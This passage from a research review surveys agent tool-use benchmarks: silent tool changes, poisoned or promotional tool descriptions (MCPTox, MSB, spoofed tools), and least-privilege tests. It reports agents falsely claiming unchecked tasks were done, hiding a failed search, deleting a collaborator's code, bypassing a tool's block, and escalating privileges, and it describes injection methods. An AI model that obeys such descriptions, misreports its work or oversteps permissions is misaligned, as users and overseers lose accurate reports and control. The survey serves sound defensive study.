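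The nearest equivalent is a programming experiment. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short and long programs, with formal rules defining each symbol, and asked for the result of running them. In one condition, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the familiar ones. Accuracy reached 90% under the ordinary rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the researchers changed the symbols and made the programs more complex.

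The largest drops therefore have two causes, changed symbols and harder programs. A follow-up on open models, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), asked them whether a program broke the supplied rules. The models did especially badly both when familiar symbols changed meaning and when unfamiliar symbols replaced them. Old habits can explain only the first failure, because a model has no habits for symbols it has hardly ever seen.

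These tests are also harder than most tool calls. In the study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, the typical human-written program took about 20 steps to run and the typical machine-generated one about 190, so a model had to apply the new rules many times without error, whereas a refund agent has to apply a new unit once. A frontier model that loses track of swapped operators in a long program might still correctly enter 25 when the documentation specifies dollars, but only a test with tools would show whether it does.

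## Experiments with missing documentation or silent changes

When a shop changes its refund tool from cents to dollars and updates the documentation, an agent only has to read the new text. With real tools, the agent often has less information. The documentation may omit the unit, or the tool may change while the agent is working and still accept calls in the old form. The agent then has to learn from the results of its calls or check the documentation without being prompted.

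An agent may fail because it never discovers how a tool works. If it had no access to the standard, this failure doesn't show that it misunderstands a norm. An agent may also fail because it learns how the tool works but keeps that belief after the tool has changed.

An agent's failure to revise a belief is better evidence about its norms, provided the agent could have found out about the change. Agents also can't learn every permission by trial and error. If a refund tool issues refunds whether or not the agent ran the eligibility check, the agent can't learn from the tool's success messages that the shop requires the check.

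### How real tools hide a wrong call

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that agents use as tools. One service searches for people by job level and company size. Small changes in how a search was written changed its results, but an agent would see an ordinary reply each time. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" found nobody and returned no error. With a hyphen in the size range instead of the comma that the service expected, the search found 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size range.

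The researchers then sent altered values to services from 27 vendors. Breaking a rule written in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values in the schema, produced an error in all 111 cases. When a rule appeared only in prose, breaking it caused a silent failure in 44 of 61 cases.

This contrast results partly from the study's setup. A checking program between the researchers and the vendors produced 110 of the 111 errors, and such a program can enforce only the rules in the schema. The program belongs to Monid, a company the researchers are affiliated with, and the services available through Monid are not a random sample. But the researchers also examined 2,501 public interface descriptions from another source. Only 15.2% of the parameters in these had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

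Twelve models then used some of the services. For one argument, a person's department, the description gave only one example of an allowed value, "executive". The models entered an invalid value in all 88 attempts. For two arguments whose descriptions listed every allowed value, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. When Li and colleagues added the full list of departments to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed, so the models had originally failed because they had not discovered the allowed values.

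The search returned no results in 94 runs. The models tried another value in 11 of these runs but never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. These responses are harder to excuse than the failed searches, because the models couldn't have known the right term but could have warned the user that the search might have failed.

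Following the documentation could also lead to the wrong result. The documentation for a car-listing service described the vehicle condition field as "used or new", but the service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used" in 23 of 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars.

### Learning a tool by using it

If documentation is missing, an agent may be able to write its own. Hallinan and colleagues tested this with ToolObserver, in which an agent attempts a task, a second model reads the record of the agent's calls and rewrites the tools' documentation, and the cycle repeats.

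In their simplest environment, the researchers gave functions anonymous names and removed all other documentation. GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with an earlier method that tries out each tool separately. In another version, the functions kept their descriptions but lost their argument lists. At first the models completed no tasks, because they kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the completion rate to 86%, close to the 95% they reached with the original documentation.

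Tools with more complicated behaviour were much harder to learn. In a chess environment, each of four tools suggested strong moves in one phase of the game and random moves in the others. Without documentation, GPT-5 chose the best tool 23.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. It reached 40.1% with ToolObserver and 64.4% with accurate documentation.

Some of the new documentation was wrong. ToolObserver recommended the opening specialist for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where that tool plays at random. An agent could follow such a description and still misuse the tool.

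*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes more of the clues. It gives the agent 28 tools for managing a simulated computer system. Random codes replace the tool names, the names of output fields, and the words for success and failure. Arguments have generic names, which the agent sees only after calling a tool with the wrong arguments. Each episode has five tasks, and the agent must solve all of them to complete it.

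The researchers then added three difficulties, first separately and then together. They reassigned a quarter of the tool codes between tasks, made 15% of valid calls return a timeout, and gave some tasks a limit of 10 actions. The table gives the percentage of 20 episodes that models completed.

| Model | Original names | Scrambled | Codes reassigned | Random failures | Time limits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
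| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Models varied widely around these averages. In the basic scrambled setting, three models completed every episode and six completed none. Part of the difference was persistence, since GPT-5.4 ended all its failed episodes before running out of actions. Counting only complete episodes also understates performance in the last column. Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episode with all three difficulties but solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks.

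### Reassigned codes and the cost of relearning

Reassigning the codes tests whether the agent can revise what it has learned, because it has to notice that a familiar code now runs a different tool. The best models still completed nearly every episode when this was the only added difficulty, but they needed many more actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 81 actions per successful episode with fixed codes and 152 with reassigned ones.

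A cheaper method exists, because the seven reassigned codes always move round in a ring. Suppose that code A used to read files but now lists users, and that code B used to list users. The agent should try B next, then the old code of whatever tool B now runs, and so on until it finds the file reader. This takes six extra calls. Each task needs four of the 28 tools, so the probability that at least one of them has moved is

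1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71,

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The expected extra cost is therefore about 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions as this and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. After finding a changed code, Gemini tried the next one in the chain 11.0% of the time, and choosing at random would have given 10.8%.

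Toh and colleagues conclude that the models search exhaustively instead of reasoning from what they already know. But the shortcut wasn't always available, because by the end of the first task the two models had successfully called only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools, and the chain could lead to one they didn't recognise. Software updates also don't rotate names in a ring. The experiment shows that strong models do revise their beliefs, but inefficiently.

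More reasoning raised completion rates but did not lead models to the shortcut. With reassigned codes, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest. A written memory also helped most of the models that had one, but it could preserve outdated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated codes slightly more often with a memory than without one.

### Staying with tools that have stopped working

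*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handles meeting requests over 90 turns and has three groups of tools for finding a free time. Only one group works at any moment, and the others return only a failure message. The working group changes after turn 15 and can change again after turns 40 and 65. For comparison, Ye also continues the run without a change at each of the two later points.

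Ye measured how often agents completed the task and how well they concentrated on the working tools. If s_k is the share of calls that go to the working group in the period after change point k, the set-shifting accuracy is the product

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

An agent that makes half its calls to the working group in each of three periods scores 0.125. It may still complete every task, because each turn needs only one call to a working tool.

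The table's completion figures cover turns 41 to 65, either with the same group still working or after a switch to a group that had never worked before. The Φ figures are averages over different sequences of changes. For the last column, Ye told the agent to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as one failed.

| Model | Completion, no change (%) | Completion, new group (%) | Φ, ordinary prompt | Φ, prompt to switch |
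|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low Φ under the ordinary prompt is misleading, because the model kept calling several groups at once and usually included the right one. It became far more selective when the prompt spelled out the strategy, so it can carry out the strategy, though it didn't adopt it without being told.

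Similar completion rates can have different causes. Just before the change at turn 40, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on the group that worked in 12 of 16 runs. When it later failed in those runs, it always went back to the group that had just stopped working, so it had failed to revise its belief. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on the group that worked in only 2 of 16 runs, and most of its failures began with a failure to discover which group worked.

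In one DeepSeek run, the agent hid such a failure from its user. The user had asked for a morning meeting. The agent tried two tools that no longer worked to find a free time, noted that they had failed, and drafted an email proposing 1:30 p.m.

### Experience that goes out of date

In Ye's test, the tools' documentation never mentioned the change, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring the documentation. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested whether agents consult documentation that does contain the answer. They built small services, including a calendar and a task list, in pairs of versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar takes an event's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in a field called "guests". The highest priority is 1 in one version of the task list and 4 in the other. Real interfaces to the task manager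 Todoist differ in the same way.

An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a similar one in the same conversation. In the valid-experience condition, both tasks used the same version of the service. In the outdated-experience condition, the version changed between the tasks without notice. Agents in the no-experience condition received only the final task.

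The service accepted outdated calls and gave the same reply as it did to correct ones. If an agent used the "attendees" field after it was renamed "guests", the calendar stored an event with no participants. But the agent could always search the current documentation before writing to the calendar, or read the stored event afterwards.

The researchers tested six models in 12,624 runs and excluded 136 of those runs, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task. The table gives the percentage of final tasks completed and the percentage of runs in which the agent searched the documentation before its first attempt to write.

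| Where the agent could find the answer | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience | Searched, no experience | Searched, outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the documentation is incomplete | 63 | 100 | 23 | 35 | 1 |
| Documentation lists the new field or value | 100 | 100 | 26 | 100 | 1 |
| Tool definition also lists the new field or value | 100 | 100 | 49 | 25 | 6 |
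| Documentation gives the new meaning of a number | 88 | 100 | 42 | 70 | 0 |

The incomplete documentation gave only the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4. In the earlier task, the user explained which end was highest. Agents with no experience had to guess, and did well when the service followed the usual convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

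The fall from 63% to 23% is weaker evidence about norms than it looks. The user's earlier explanation was the only statement of the rule the agent had received, so applying it again was reasonable. The agent's mistake was failing to read back the result, which would have revealed the error. The tests with complete documentation are a fairer measure of whether calls depend on the current standard. In those tests, agents with outdated experience failed more than half the time.

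### One success is enough to stop the reading

Without experience of a tool, the models in these tests searched the documentation when they needed to and nearly always followed it correctly. After one success with the tool, they almost never looked again, whether or not the tool had changed, and could instead copy their earlier call. A single successful call can create this habit without any special training. A tester who introduces every tool in a fresh conversation would miss it.

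Even when the tool definition in the prompt listed the current field or value, agents with outdated experience still copied the old one in 69% of their first writes. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but kept using it, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

In the tests where a calendar field changed and the tool definition listed the current one, most agents had never looked up the old documentation. They still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs, so their own earlier success with that field was enough to make them reuse it.

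Agents have some reason not to check the documentation every time, since most tools don't change in the middle of a conversation. When Xu and colleagues told agents with valid experience to read the documentation first, input text rose by 40% with no gain in success. This may justify skipping a search, but it does not justify ignoring a definition already in the prompt or telling the user that an unchecked task is done. Agents made this claim in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

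Qwen3.8-Flash was the exception. When the typed tool definitions were complete, it made the outdated call first in 88% of runs, but it read back the stored result every time and corrected all its mistakes. MiniMax-M3 never read back its results and succeeded in only 5% of runs. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs with an outdated call succeeded when the model then read back the result, compared with one of 184 when it didn't. A model can therefore score highly by checking its results, without paying more attention to the documentation.

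Agents' success rate fell as they gained more outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents also carried the old usage into new sessions through their own notes and saved scripts, although these did less harm than an earlier conversation. On tasks that required information from the earlier session, agents with outdated experience succeeded 47% of the time when they had the conversation and 72% when they had a memory file they had written.

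### What makes an agent check again

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. The table gives success with outdated experience. A dash means they did not test the combination.

| Addition | Complete documentation (%) | Incomplete documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 23 |
| Notice that the service has been updated | 50 | – |
| System prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first | 29 | – |
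| Same instruction beside the final request | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91 | 69 |

The instruction to read the documentation had opposite effects depending on its position. When it was in the system prompt, agents followed it for the earlier task in 98% of runs but for the final task in only 4%. Having read the documentation once may have made them more confident that they knew it. Placing the instruction beside the final request made every agent search, but searching helped only when the documentation contained the answer.

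Reading back the result worked in both settings but required more than twice the usual number of model calls. Changing the services to return the stored object after every write raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned object showed the error, but the agent did nothing about it.

Instructions to check don't always work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of six models. The models reacted to 91.3% of faults that produced an error message, but to only 58.8% of faults that produced a plausible wrong value. Telling the models to check after each call did not eliminate this difference. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. The calendar agents had an easier check because they could compare the stored event with the user's request.

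Researchers can also make agents look more careful than they are by writing the earlier conversation themselves. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent checked its result by reading it back, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when the experience came from the agent's own earlier task. The agents copied the checking step along with the call. Testers who want to know how an agent handles change should therefore let it build up its own experience.

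### Stronger models and changes during a task

None of the six models in *Experience Rot* was among the strongest available in late 2026. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on programming tasks that change partway through. They paused each agent, saved its work, and resumed it twice from the same point, once with the change and once without. This separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the original task.

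All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.01% to 18.33%. In one group of scenarios, a tool, its schema or the agent's permissions changed so that earlier calls no longer worked. No system succeeded in that group both with and without the change.

An agent had to pass every check that applied, including checks that it had preserved other people's work and gathered fresh evidence. It could adopt the new interface correctly and still fail, so these figures don't measure how often agents made outdated calls. A score of zero for every system also doesn't show which step caused the failures.

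In one run, a collaborator added a function to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug there. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while finishing the repair. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work revealed the deletion.

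## Experiments with misleading or hostile documentation

An agent that obeys every tool description passes when the refund tool's documented unit changes from cents to dollars, but fails when the description also contains an instruction to email the customer's card details to an outside address.

The norm under test is that an agent should treat documentation as evidence of what a tool does, but not as authority to change whom the agent serves. An agent can't apply this norm from a sentence's form alone. Legitimate documentation can also require the agent to do something else first, as the shop's rule that an eligibility check must come before a refund does, or forbid a tool's former use, as in the OpenAgent experiments. The agent has to consider what a required action is for and whether the author had the right to require it. A tool's author is usually the best source on its arguments, but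 has a motive to exaggerate how the tool compares with its rivals and has no right to make rules for other people's tools.

### Descriptions that advertise a tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the tool that a request needed and edited one copy's description. They ran each test in both orders because models favour whichever tool comes first. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

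Adding unsupported claims of superiority and priority made GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, use the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. The effects of other claims depended more on the model. Mentioning well-known companies or people made GPT-4.1 use the edited copy up to 44% more often than the original but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

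The copies did the same thing, so neither choice harmed the user. Claims that a tool was actively maintained also attracted GPT-4.1, and if true, they would be a good reason to choose that tool. These results show that advertising can determine which of two identical tools a model chooses, a choice the models otherwise made largely by position, but not that a model would choose an advertised tool over a better one.

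Models can depart from their usual preferences when tools differ in what they can do. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five recent models and found that changes to the argument list affected their choices more than changes to the description. When the task was to send an email with a copy to a second person, and only one tool supported copies, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. The descriptions in this test were accurate, so it doesn't show whether false ones would have changed the choice.

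In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite tools' names and descriptions. Each of their ten tasks had five suitable tools, so a tool would get about 20% of the calls if models chose evenly. The table compares the rewritten tools with tools that had one fixed piece of promotional text added.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Rewritten by ToolTweak (%) | Fixed promotional text (%) |
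|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The fixed text, which was crude advertising, worked better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though the ToolTweak figures count only the best version of each tool. Paraphrasing the descriptions made the models choose more evenly among the tools, which suggests that their choices depended partly on the wording and not only on what the tools did.

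In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai, Sun and Tao tested much subtler descriptions, written for a rogue tool that imitates an honest one. GPT-5 chose the rogue tool in up to 92.13% of cases. The average was 81.91% across four models that played no part in refining the descriptions. The researchers wrote only the descriptions and did not build working malicious tools.

People also ranked six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The refined descriptions averaged 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03, and automatic detectors flagged at most 4.25% of the refined ones. This is a serious security problem but weak evidence about the norm, because an agent can't be faulted for missing a deception that its documentation doesn't reveal.

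For comparison, Dai and colleagues also tested an earlier method whose descriptions openly commanded the agent to choose the tool. People found these descriptions much more suspicious, with an average rank of 2.68, but GPT-5 still chose the tools in 80.85% of cases on one benchmark and 88.65% on another. This result is more informative because the agent could have seen that the text was trying to direct it.

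The norm is clearest when the user has already chosen a tool. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for programming documentation from a particular service. The agent instead went to a rival service whose description encouraged agents to use it for any coding task. The agent put a tool author's preference above its user's instruction, though this is one example and not a measured rate.

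### Instructions unrelated to the tool

A hostile tool description can enable a successful attack even if the agent never calls that tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers. Their descriptions contained instructions to misuse other, legitimate tools. The benchmark has 1,348 cases, and the researchers ran it on 20 model configurations, some of which were the same model with reasoning turned on or off.

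The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. The most successful kind, at 46.7%, changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. It may have worked best because the agent still called the tool that the user's request required.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models on 2,000 cases, running real tools and checking afterwards whether the harm had occurred. Its 12 types of attack succeeded in 40.35% of cases on average. The one type that consists solely of instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 20.21% of cases. The table compares it with a type in which a tool's result is disguised as a message from the user.

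| Model | User tasks completed under attack (%) | All attacks succeeded (%) | Instructions in description succeeded (%) | Result posing as user succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 18.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 37.2 | 48.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.9 | 52.5 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0 | 58.6 | 2.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
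| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 47.2 | 1.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 32.5 | 27.1 | 2.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1 | 30.3 | 52.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool results that posed as user messages, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions nearly half the time. OpenAI's published rules may help explain this, because they give tool outputs no authority but don't make clear whether tool definitions have any. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite weakness, so a model that resists hostile text from one source may not resist it from another.

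Another type of attack added an argument that the tool didn't need, such as the name of the language model. Agents supplied it in 76.5% of cases. Here the norm of including every required argument conflicts with the norm of not sharing unnecessary information.

### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. The results across all attacks mostly fit this conclusion, with GPT-5 as the main exception, but the results for instructions in tool descriptions do not. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the fewest user tasks but was the second most vulnerable to these instructions, while GPT-4o-mini completed 72% of user tasks and almost never followed the instructions.

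Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning made all four sizes of Qwen3 more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate for the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.0% to 41.8%. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion, and the 235-billion less than the 32-billion.

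More recent results show that capable models can also be very resistant to attack. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, before that autumn's releases, using 45 attack scenarios and 12 software setups with working tools and a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of all tests, but in only 0.4% of those on Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% of those on Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

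Anthropic's newer models resisted better than its older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, whose rates were 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that a developer's work on alignment matters more than a model's size or age, though they didn't measure that work.

### What resistance proves

A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. MCPTox's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 61.8% of cases, while the instructions in MSB's tool descriptions succeeded in 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Wang and colleagues also took instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and put them in tool descriptions. These succeeded against Qwen3 8B in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks.

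An agent may also resist because it never took in the hostile text. In MCPTox, even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks had no visible effect on what the agent did, so the agent may have silently rejected the instruction or paid no attention to it. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested instructions hidden in invisible characters, which failed in all 209 tests, but an agent that can't decode an instruction passes such a test without judging it.

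The surrounding software can also stop an attack, even when the model doesn't resist it. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's setups, the software rejected tools with duplicate names, and they counted 250 such cases as resistance although no model had received the tool's description. In another, models wrote the harmful calls but the software rarely completed them. For Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter stopped some tests before the model produced anything. The researchers excluded these tests, and counting them all as successful attacks would raise the model's attack success rate from 0.4% to 13.5%.

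Claude Opus 4.8 gave clearer evidence of reading the descriptions, explicitly refusing 223 times and citing the poisoned description. But such refusals could come either from trained suspicion of certain phrases or from an understanding of who has authority. A simple scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner has no understanding of authority, so recognising phrases can account for some resistance. Opus 4.8 resisted in far more than 20 scenarios, but it could have learned many more patterns in training than the scanner has.

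Poisoned descriptions in Chinese or German succeeded in 66.0% of tests across all models, compared with 27.2% for poisoned descriptions overall. The Chinese and German descriptions also differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with models having learned to distrust mainly English phrases. An agent that understood the norm should apply it in any language it reads well.

Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. In 4 of the 10 tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the instruction as an attack and then carried it out.

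A tester could check whether an agent understands the norm or just distrusts forceful wording by giving it two refund tools that both take amounts in dollars. The tools' descriptions are equally forceful, but one requires an eligibility check before each refund and the other requires an email containing the customer's card details. An agent that understands the norm runs the check, sends no email and enters 25 for any $25 refund it makes. An agent that distrusts forceful wording may also skip the check, and one that doesn't read the description may enter 2500, assuming the amount is in cents.

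The grader must judge the same behaviour the same way under both descriptions. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* that their own grader did not. It could record a successful attack only when the documentation was hostile, so identical, authorised actions could count as harmless in one condition and as an attack in the other. On regrading, they changed 58 labels from attack or attempted attack to authorised behaviour, which left only three transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. They recommend relabelling the test condition while keeping the recorded behaviour fixed, and rejecting the grader if its verdict changes.

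### Writing descriptions from the code

TRUSTDESC discards a tool's original description and writes a new one from the tool's code, so the agent doesn't have to judge a stranger's text. The system first isolates the code the tool uses and removes the programmers' comments. A language model then drafts a description, and an agent tests the draft's claims by running the tool. For example, one draft wrongly stated that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. A trial call produced an error, and the system corrected the description.

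Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools on 208 tasks. Agents completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original tool descriptions and 87.7% with the new versions. They also collected seven publicly reported cases of hostile or misleading descriptions. They compared the original and new texts and found that the new versions contained none of the harmful instructions or biased terms, but they did not run agents on them.

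The new descriptions could also reveal norms that developers had left out. The spreadsheet tool blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. After the tool returned an error, an agent bypassed the block by writing the same formula with a different tool. With the new description, the agent could decline the task before making a call.

TRUSTDESC moves the need for trust from the description to the code, so someone still has to check that the code is harmless and that the server actually runs it. The code must also be available, and Ye and colleagues left out 8 of the 20 servers they sampled because those servers ran remotely or required paid accounts. An attacker can still try to influence the new description by choosing flattering names for functions and variables. In 15 rounds of such attempts, where a rate of 50% would mean no preference, agents chose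 the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, and the rate did not rise steadily.

A tool's code also doesn't contain every norm for using it. The refund tool's code may show that amounts are in cents, but the rule about eligibility checks may exist only in the shop's documentation. A description written from the code would then leave out that rule along with any hostile instructions, and the shop would have to give the agent the rule another way, such as in the system prompt.

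## Tests of rules about when a tool may be used

An agent that issues refunds can enter the right amount and still break a norm if the order never passed its eligibility check. To test norms about permission, researchers have to control what makes a tool call permissible and know which alternatives the agent had.

### Choosing the least powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested the norm of least privilege with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. One tool makes the change through the normal HR procedure, with its checks and audit log, while another bypasses the checks by writing directly to the employee database.

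The lower-privilege tools can return a temporary error, such as a failed connection, that has nothing to do with permissions. The agent has five turns, so it can retry a tool or try another of the same kind. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a tool t_h while it still has an untried tool t_l with

p(t_l) < p(t_h),

where p is a tool's privilege level.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 escalated in 53 scenarios. It chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 of them, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

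The ordinary prompt only instructed the agent to select the most appropriate tool and did not mention least privilege, so these results show what agents do by default, not whether they disobey a stated rule. When Yang and colleagues added an instruction to prefer minimal permissions, agents chose over-privileged tools less often, but the instruction helped less once tools began to fail.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably teach it least privilege. AgentAlign cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training directly on least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The training and test scenarios shared the same design, so this improvement shows transfer to new tasks but not to tasks built differently.

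### Privilege labels and an irrelevant label

An agent may choose a powerful tool because it doesn't recognise how powerful the tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models, using all 544 scenarios, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They added a short note to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 8/10". In other conditions, they gave the agent a least-privilege instruction, either alone or with the notes. In a control condition, the notes had the same format but gave each tool's typical response time.

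In the main setting, the first call to each weaker tool failed and a repeated call succeeded. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones.

| Model | Nothing added | Response time (control) | Privilege shown | Instruction | Privilege and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 |
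| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 42.5 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The control shows that the content of the privilege notes mattered. Any note makes a description longer and might lead an agent to read it more carefully, but notes giving response times didn't help.

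The control also showed that irrelevant text can be harmful. With response times in the descriptions, DeepSeek-v3.2 ended 12.3% of scenarios without calling any tool, down from 32.7%, and its rate of premature escalation rose by 12 points. Showing privilege lowered that rate by 25 points compared with the control, about twice the reduction compared with unchanged descriptions. Response time is an imperfect control because an agent could sensibly prefer a faster tool, but it has no bearing on how much authority a tool carries.

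A lower rate of premature escalation can still hide violations. ToolPrivBench doesn't count an escalation as premature if the agent has already tried every weaker tool, even though in this setup any of them would have worked on a second call. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without the privilege notes, it tried one weaker tool and then escalated. With the notes, it tried all three before escalating, so the escalation wasn't counted. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, the notes raised the share that this model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to only 21.5%, while adding the instruction raised it to 51.1%.

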